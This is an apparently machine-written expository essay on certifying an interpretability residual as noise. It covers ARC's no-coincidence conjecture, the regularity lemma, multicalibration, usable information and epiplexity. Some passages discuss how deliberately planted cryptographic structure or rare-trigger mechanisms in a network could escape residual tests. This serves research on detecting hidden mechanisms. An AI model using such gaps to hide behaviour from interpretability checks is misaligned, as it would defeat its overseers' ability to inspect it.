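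ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes this precise for reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output. Take a circuit $C$ with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits. It has the property $P$ if no input that ends in $n$ zeros gives an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there is an efficient checking program $V$, which receives the circuit and a string of advice $\pi$, such that:

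- for every circuit with property $P$, there is some $\pi$ that makes $V$ accept, and its length grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such $\pi$ exists.

To see why $P$ is outrageous, suppose that a random circuit assigns outputs to inputs at random. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and each has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is about

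$$\left(1 - 2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

With $n = 20$, about a million of the trillion relevant inputs should give such an output, and the chance that none does is about 1 in $10^{455{,}000}$.

Some circuits do have $P$. For example, a circuit that flips every bit obviously has it, because it turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture implies that every circuit with $P$ has some feature that most random circuits lack and that can be identified with a short piece of advice.

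ARC first tried a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input, but this didn't work. Many natural kinds of random circuit almost always give a constant output, so the property isn't surprising. A checker could also do well without advice by trying a few random inputs. Random reversible circuits behave much more like random functions, and testing a few inputs gives little evidence about whether a very rare output ever occurs.

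### Why 99% and not 100%?

Checking $P$ exactly is at least as hard as showing that a logic puzzle has no solution. ARC shows this by turning any such puzzle into a reversible circuit. The circuit receives three blocks of $n$ bits, $x$, $y$ and $z$, where $x$ is a candidate solution. If $x$ solves the puzzle, the circuit leaves everything unchanged. Otherwise, it flips every bit of $z$. When $z$ is all zeros, the output ends in zeros only if $x$ is a solution, so the circuit has $P$ exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

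A solution is a short, easily checked certificate that a puzzle can be solved. Problems with such certificates for "yes" answers form the class NP, and problems with such certificates for "no" answers form the class coNP. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, in which case there isn't always a short certificate that a puzzle has no solution. If $V$ had to reject every circuit without $P$, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

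The 99% requirement allows $V$ to wrongly accept some circuits that have suspicious structure. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the rest in a way that looks random. It has $P$ with probability about $1/e$, or 37%. ARC expects $V$ to accept every circuit of this kind, including those without $P$, because such circuits are rare among random circuits. The advice therefore gives a reason to think that $P$ could hold, but doesn't have to prove it.

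*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that, given an extra assumption, the 99% can be pushed arbitrarily close to 100% of the circuits without $P$. The method translates each circuit that $V$ accepts into another that has $P$ exactly when the original does, and requires $V$ to accept both. The assumption is that each translation exposes at least a fixed share of the remaining mistakes. If that share were 10%, 44 rounds would reduce the error rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

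The assumption could fail if the translation preserved whatever caused $V$'s errors. The checking time might also grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. In reply, ARC's researchers found the stronger conjecture plausible but saw no particular reason to believe the assumption. They pointed out that if the checking time grew slowly enough, $V$ could become perfect, which would imply NP = coNP. The argument therefore doesn't refute the conjecture, although its author is inclined to think the conjecture is false.

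### What if the conjecture is false?

The conjecture would be hard to disprove, because a disproof would also settle whether P = NP, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If NP = coNP, a perfect $V$ exists, so a disproof would show that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P ≠ NP. ARC suspects that the conjecture can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics even if it is true, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has $P$ by sheer luck.

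ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks can be explained in its sense, and change its research direction, if the conjecture were false. Its programme depends on surprising properties having explanations, and a trained network's low loss is one such property because random weights almost never achieve it.

Dunbar and Aaronson suggest that if the conjecture is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that we should expect AI models to contain them. Its falsity alone would not imply either claim, because the conjecture covers every circuit with $P$. A few exceptional circuits at each size could be enough to refute it, even if all the others had short explanations.

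Even if the conjecture is true, it would also be of limited help in certifying noise. It implies that suitable advice exists, but not that anyone can find it. If researchers search for advice and fail, they still can't conclude that no advice would work, because that is again a claim about every possible description.

### From circuits to neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson want a version of the conjecture for neural networks. To tell what would count as a coincidence, they first need random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. They find that very wide, deep random networks have this property exactly when the activation function, which each neuron applies to its total input, is nonlinear and has an average of zero over inputs that follow a standard bell curve.

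The reason is how correlations pass from layer to layer. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its outputs have a positive average that all inputs share. Two inputs with a correlation of zero at one layer have a correlation of $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, at the next, and their correlation approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. With a function symmetrical around zero, such as tanh, correlations shrink towards zero instead. They also shrink with ReLU if one subtracts its average output, about 0.4.

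The proposed conjecture concerns random tanh networks with $n$ inputs, each 1 or −1, and $n$ outputs, where no input vector makes all the outputs negative. This property doesn't seem to be rare. There are $2^n$ input vectors, and each has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of making all $n$ outputs negative, so on average one does. If the outputs are nearly independent, the chance that none does is about $1/e$, or 37%. A checker that accepts every network with this property would then accept at least 37% or so of random networks, so it could not reject 99% of them.

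A stricter property would probably fix this. An example is the property that no input makes the first half of the outputs all negative, which has an estimated chance of about $e^{-2^{n/2}}$ of holding. Dunbar and Aaronson acknowledge a further difficulty. Their result leaves more dependence between outputs than random reversible circuits have, and removing it might take exponentially wide networks. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

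### Facts that hold for no short reason

Critics of the general principle argue that many mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than checking them. A small program might stop after exactly 100 steps, and often the only way to explain this is to run it. Logicians also know of short statements whose shortest proofs are astronomically long. There seems to be no reason why circuits should be free of such facts.

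One reply is that a reason doesn't have to be a proof. ARC's example is Chebyshev's bias, the tendency for primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 to outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand informally why this happens, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

Another reply is that most of these facts aren't outrageous. If something happens by chance 1% of the time, we should expect it in about ten of 1,024 cases without any special reason. $P$ is different because there are too few circuits to expect even one to have it by luck. For $n = 20$, specifying one of ARC's random circuits takes at most about 231,000 bits, so there are at most about $2^{231{,}000}$ of them. Each has an estimated $2^{-1{,}500{,}000}$ chance of having $P$ by luck.

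Critics can answer that any system for writing down reasons will miss some structure, just as every system of proof misses some truths. ARC's researchers report that small random circuits with $P$ had obvious structure, but this is weak evidence about large ones. The objection is convincing against the claim that every regularity has a short reason, but it still lacks a counterexample to the narrower conjecture or a way to construct one.

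### What is training likely to produce?

Chaitin's theorem applies to every residual above the limit, however the network was produced, so no improvement in training will make it possible to prove that a large residual is incompressible. Hidden cryptographic structure, by contrast, depends on how the network was produced, because somebody or something has to put it there.

Ordinary training seems unlikely to do so by accident. It changes weights in small steps that reduce the loss, and getting close to a secure generator's seed wouldn't reduce the loss. Even with 255 of the seed's 256 bits right, the output agrees with the correct one on only about half of its bits, the same as with a random seed. This argument doesn't cover a network that someone has deliberately tampered with, or one trained on the steps of a cipher one at a time.

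Structure also doesn't have to be cryptographic to escape notice, because the tests researchers run on residuals are far weaker than "every efficient test". A linear formula misses even the product of two features. Finzi and colleagues suggest that smaller gaps in computing power may also matter in machine learning, such as the gap between quadratic or cubic time and somewhat longer.

The mechanisms researchers have found in residuals so far, such as the doubled frequency in the modular addition networks and the attention heads behind some of GPT-2's wrong names, were fairly simple. This is some evidence that training tends to leave structure people can find, but it is biased, because a mechanism too hard to find would still be counted as noise.

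## Can a residual be certified as noise for a limited class of tests?

Researchers can fix a class of tests in advance and rule out any structure in a large residual that those tests would detect, but they cannot rule out every kind of structure. *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, 2008) proves the closest thing to such a certificate, a theorem now called the regularity lemma. The lemma splits any bounded function into a fairly simple explanation and a residual that no test in the class can distinguish from noise, up to a small tolerance.

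### Adding tests until none of them works

Let $g(x)$ be a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes, such as the probability it assigns to a particular answer. Let $h(x)$ be the hypothesis's prediction of $g(x)$, and let $r = g - h$ be the residual. A test is a function $f(x)$ with values between −1 and 1, and its correlation with the residual is $E[fr]$, the average of $f(x)r(x)$ over the inputs. Noise that averages zero and is independent of the input has zero correlation with every test.

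Choose a class of tests that contains the negative of each of its members, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Then:

1. Look for a test in the class with $E[fr] > \varepsilon$.
2. If there is one, add $\varepsilon f$ to $h$ and return to step 1.
3. If there is none, stop.

Each round reduces the average squared error by more than $\varepsilon^2$:

$$E[r^2] - E[(r - \varepsilon f)^2] = 2\varepsilon E[fr] - \varepsilon^2 E[f^2] > 2\varepsilon^2 - \varepsilon^2 = \varepsilon^2.$$

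The squared error is at most 1 at the start and can't fall below 0, so the process stops within $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, which is 400 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Trevisan and colleagues start from $h = 0$, but the argument also works from an existing hypothesis. If its squared error is 0.1, the process stops within 40 rounds for the same $\varepsilon$.

In the earlier example, $a$ and $b$ are +1 or −1 and mark whether a sentence is French and whether it is a question. Suppose the network outputs 1 when a sentence has both properties or neither, and 0 otherwise, while the hypothesis always predicts ½. The residual is then $ab/2$. If the class of tests contains only $a$, $b$ and their negatives, the residual passes immediately. If the class also contains $ab$, that test has a correlation of 0.5 with the residual, and the process adds $0.05ab$ to the hypothesis nine times before stopping. The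 new hypothesis predicts 0.95 when the network outputs 1 and 0.05 when it outputs 0.

### Keeping the explanation within bounds

This version of the process has a flaw: $h$ could be as large as 20 after 400 steps of 0.05, although the network's output never exceeds 1. Trevisan and colleagues' 2008 solution allowed up to $8/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, or 3,200 in this example. They brought the limit back to $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the version they published in 2009.

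They keep a running total $s$ of all the steps and let $h$ be $s$ cut off at 0 and 1. A step that pushes $s$ from 1.2 to 1.25 no longer changes $h$, so the squared error alone can't measure progress. They use this quantity instead:

$$E\big[(g-h)^2 + 2(h-s)(g-h)\big].$$

The second term is never negative. If $s$ is above 1, then $h = 1$, so neither $h - s$ nor $g - h$ can be positive. The same holds in reverse below 0. Writing $s'$ and $h'$ for the values after a step, some algebra shows that the quantity inside the average falls by

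$$2\varepsilon f(g-h) - \big[(s'-h)^2 - (s'-h')^2\big].$$

The square bracket is at most $\varepsilon^2$ in every case:

- If $s$ was between 0 and 1, then $h = s$, so $s' - h$ is just the step $\varepsilon f$.
- If $s$ was above 1 and stays there, $h$ and $h'$ are both 1 and the bracket is zero.
- If $s$ drops from above 1 to below it, the bracket is $(s'-1)^2$, which is less than the square of the whole step.

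The cases below 0 follow by symmetry. The quantity therefore falls by more than $2\varepsilon^2 - \varepsilon^2 = \varepsilon^2$ per round on average, as before.

### What the residual has passed

Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, treat $g(x)$ and $h(x)$ as the biases of two coins that decide a yes-or-no answer. If the residual passes, someone who sees an input and an answer, and can use only tests from the class, can hardly tell which coin produced the answer. Computer scientists call this kind of guarantee outcome indistinguishability. It makes the fourth sense of "noise" precise because it specifies both the tests and the null model.

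The explanation can still be wrong about individual inputs. If the network computes one scrambled digit of its input, predicting ½ every time may pass every test in the class while explaining nothing. Trevisan and colleagues say the guarantee roughly means that the tests can't distinguish inputs where $h$ is too high from inputs where it is too low. They also prove that if $g$ takes only two values, every function in the class has at least about half the average error of $h$.

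For outputs with more than two values, such as activations, the certificate covers only averages. A residual whose sign looks random can pass even if its size is easy to predict. Researchers who care about the size would have to repeat the process with the squared residual as the target.

### Searching the class

The lemma guarantees that the process will stop, but researchers still have to carry out step 1, which is easy for some classes of tests. For example, the networks of Gross and colleagues take four numbers as input, and one class contains every test that depends on only two of them and outputs +1 or −1. Each pair of positions has $2^{4096}$ such tests, too many to try individually. But researchers could average the residual over all lists with the same two numbers in those positions, which gives 4,096 averages. The best test is +1 where the average is positive and −1 where it is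 negative. Its correlation with the residual is the mean absolute value of these averages, so a single pass through the 16.8 million lists covers the whole class for that pair.

Linear tests are easy too, so regressions on the errors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a practical example of a test class. But if the class consists of all small neural networks, the usual way to search it is to train one to predict the residual. If that fails, there may be no good test, or training may have missed it. Casacuberta and colleagues note that finding a suitable $h$ can be computationally hard even when $g$ is in the class. Many algorithms in this field assume access to a subroutine that can find a good test. Without one, a failed search is evidence that the residual is noise for that class, but it doesn't certify it.

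The class of tests also has to be weaker than the network. Otherwise it could include a test that computes the sign of the residual, and only a tiny residual would pass.

### A longer explanation

Every round adds a term to the explanation $h$. Linear terms add up to a single linear formula, but if the tests are small neural networks, $h$ may end up containing 400 networks.

Some growth is unavoidable in general, because an explanation can't always be simpler than the tests it has to pass. Trevisan and colleagues show this with a function, similar to a hash, that has almost no correlation with anything a circuit of a given size can compute. If an explanation is no larger than that size, a somewhat larger test can easily detect what it misses, because the function itself can serve as the test.

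The process can therefore move a mechanism out of the residual without anybody understanding it. In the modular addition networks, a class of tests that included the right cosines would probably have picked up the doubled frequency that compensates for the main mechanism's weakness. That frequency would then have appeared in $h$ as one term among many, with nothing to indicate its purpose. Researchers would still have to interpret the terms, although a list of tests that correlate with the residual is a good place to start.

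### Rare mechanisms

Suppose a hidden mechanism reverses the network's answer on 1% of inputs and does nothing on the rest. Even a test that identifies exactly those inputs has a correlation of at most 0.01 with the residual, so the residual passes at a tolerance of 0.05. To catch a mechanism that acts on one input in a million, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.000001, which would raise the limit on the number of rounds to a trillion.

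Researchers can also change the mixture of inputs. If they suspect that a mechanism responds to medical questions, they can run the process on medical questions alone, where the mechanism would no longer be rare. This works only for triggers they can guess, and a certificate for one mixture of inputs doesn't automatically hold for another.

### How much data does a certificate need?

When a network has too many possible inputs to list, researchers have to estimate the correlations from a random sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far such an estimate is likely to be off. For $n$ independent values between −1 and 1, the sample average differs from the true average by more than $t$ with a probability of at most $2e^{-nt^2/2}$. With $M$ tests, the chance that at least one estimate is off by that much is at most $M$ times larger. Keeping it below $q$ requires

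$$n \ge \frac{2}{t^2}\ln\frac{2M}{q}.$$

For a failure probability of 1%, this gives:

| Number of tests | Margin of error $t$ | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| One million | 0.01 | 382,000 |
| One billion | 0.01 | 520,000 |
| All products of ten out of 1,000 features | 0.01 | 1.2 million |
| One million | 0.001 | 38 million |

If all the estimates in the first row are at most 0.04, researchers can be 99% confident that no true correlation exceeds 0.05. These figures apply when the network's output and the explanation lie between 0 and 1. If they range from −1 to 1, the residual can be twice as large, and the first row would need about 1.53 million samples.

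Adding tests requires few extra samples, because $M$ appears inside a logarithm. Computing time is a bigger obstacle. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ products of ten features, and without a shortcut, evaluating each on 1.2 million samples would take roughly 10,000 years at a billion billion evaluations per second.

### Why new tests need new data

The formula holds only if researchers choose the tests before they see the sample. Suppose the residual is a series of 10,000 coin tosses worth +1 or −1. A single test's estimated correlation will typically be about 0.01 away from zero by chance, and the largest of a million such estimates will be about 0.05, although the true correlation is zero. The formula allows for this because it counts all million tests.

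But the formula can't cover a test that someone builds from the data. One example is the function that equals the residual on every sampled input and 0 everywhere else. Its correlation with the residual is 1 in the sample, though its true correlation is close to 0. To cover this test, $M$ would have to count every function that other data could have produced in the same way, which is $2^n$ functions for $n$ coin tosses. With $t = 0.01$, the required number of samples would then be about 14,000 times the number collected, however many researchers collect.

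A researcher who plots the residual, notices a pattern and tests for it on the same data makes a milder version of this mistake. The same problem can arise in the regularity process, because each round changes the residual in a way that depends on the sample. Using new data in every round would solve this, but would take up to about 200 million samples for 400 rounds and a million tests. Building the explanation on one dataset and running all the tests once on a fresh sample of 382,000 takes far less data. If the check fails, the next attempt needs another fresh sample.

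### Stronger guarantees for subgroups

Several other measures of structure also depend on what an observer can compute. No published study seems to have applied these measures, or the regularity lemma, to the residual of an interpretability hypothesis, except by using ordinary regression, which is a special case of one of the measures.

Multicalibration comes from research on fairness. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that the lemma's guarantee is the same as "multiaccuracy", which requires predictions to be right on average for every group in a chosen collection. Multicalibration also requires them to be right on average among the inputs within each group that receive the same prediction.

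Suppose an explanation predicts 0.9 for half of all inputs and 0.1 for the other half, when the network's true averages are 0.8 and 0.2. The errors cancel over all inputs, so a test of the overall average would miss them. Multicalibration would detect that the explanation is overconfident in both halves.

A multicalibrated explanation divides the inputs into a limited number of pieces. Within each piece, the tests can't distinguish the network's answers from tosses of a coin with a fixed bias. The guarantee excludes very small pieces, so rare mechanisms can go undetected here too. According to *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025), the computation needed for multicalibration necessarily grows exponentially with the number of possible answers, while the computation needed for the weaker lemma grows only polynomially. A language model chooses among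 tens of thousands of words or parts of words, so full multicalibration over its vocabulary is infeasible.

In principle, minimizing the loss can provide the guarantee without a separate search. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, for all but a few network sizes, the network with the lowest squared loss of its size is multicalibrated against smaller networks. The argument is similar to the one for the lemma. If a small network could detect a pattern in the errors, a somewhat larger network could include it and reduce the loss. However, ordinary training doesn't guarantee the lowest possible loss, and an explanation that is a large neural network would itself need explaining.

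### Information that a given observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure how much $X$ helps to predict $Y$ for someone restricted to a family $V$ of predictors:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X).$$

Here $H_V(Y)$ is the lowest average loss that a predictor in the family can achieve without seeing $X$, and $H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest with $X$. If the family contains every predictor, the usable information is the ordinary mutual information. For linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, it equals $R^2$ times the variance of $Y$, so the regressions on SAE errors have already measured usable information for a linear observer.

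An encrypted message shows why the family matters. In theory it contains as much information about the sender's plans as the original text, but someone who can't break the code can use almost none of it. Similarly, a residual could be useless to a linear formula but fully informative to a later layer of the network.

Usable information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. It measures how predictable the residual is when computed from the activations to the residual, and what a monitor could learn by reading the residual when computed from the residual to some property, such as whether a text is French. Xu and colleagues prove that estimates from samples are reliable if the family isn't too rich. For linear formulas, with activations, predicted values and weights all scaled to a length of at most 1, their bound gives an accuracy of ±0.1 nats with 99% confidence from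 about 168,000 samples. This is coarse, since the largest possible value in that setting is 0.5 nats.

The nearest application in interpretability is *Conditional probing* (2021), which measures how much a language model's internal representation adds to a baseline when predicting a property, such as a word's part of speech. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a similar quantity to compare representations. If the baseline were an SAE's reconstruction and the representation were the full activation, the same calculation would measure how much the residual helps a chosen family of predictors predict a chosen property.

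### How much is there to learn?

Epiplexity, a measure proposed by Finzi and colleagues, doesn't require naming a property or a list of tests. To apply it to a residual, researchers could train a model to predict the residual from the activations and track its loss. Finzi and colleagues estimate structure as the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 to 3 bits per value over the first million values and then stays flat, the area is a million bits. The remaining 3 bits per value count as noise for that model.

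The area is only a rough estimate because it is the difference between two upper limits, which isn't a reliable limit itself. A more rigorous method trains a second model on data generated by the first and counts the bits needed to guide it, but this is typically 2 to 10 times slower. In Finzi and colleagues' experiments, the area was usually several times larger than that method's figure, although the two correlated well.

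A low value doesn't prove that there is no mechanism. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, where each cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Under one such rule, rule 54, the models kept improving and learned a lot of structure. Under rule 30, which is just as short, they made no progress, so the data counted as pure noise. But in another experiment with only 8 steps of rule 30, a model learned to predict the result as well as possible. The same mechanism can therefore look like noise or structure depending on how many steps it runs.

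Unlike these models, researchers who study a network can also read its weights. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that the structure in simulated prices can collapse once the learner receives the simulator's code. Likewise, the measure is informative about a network's residual only for an observer who doesn't have the weights or lacks the compute to run the network.
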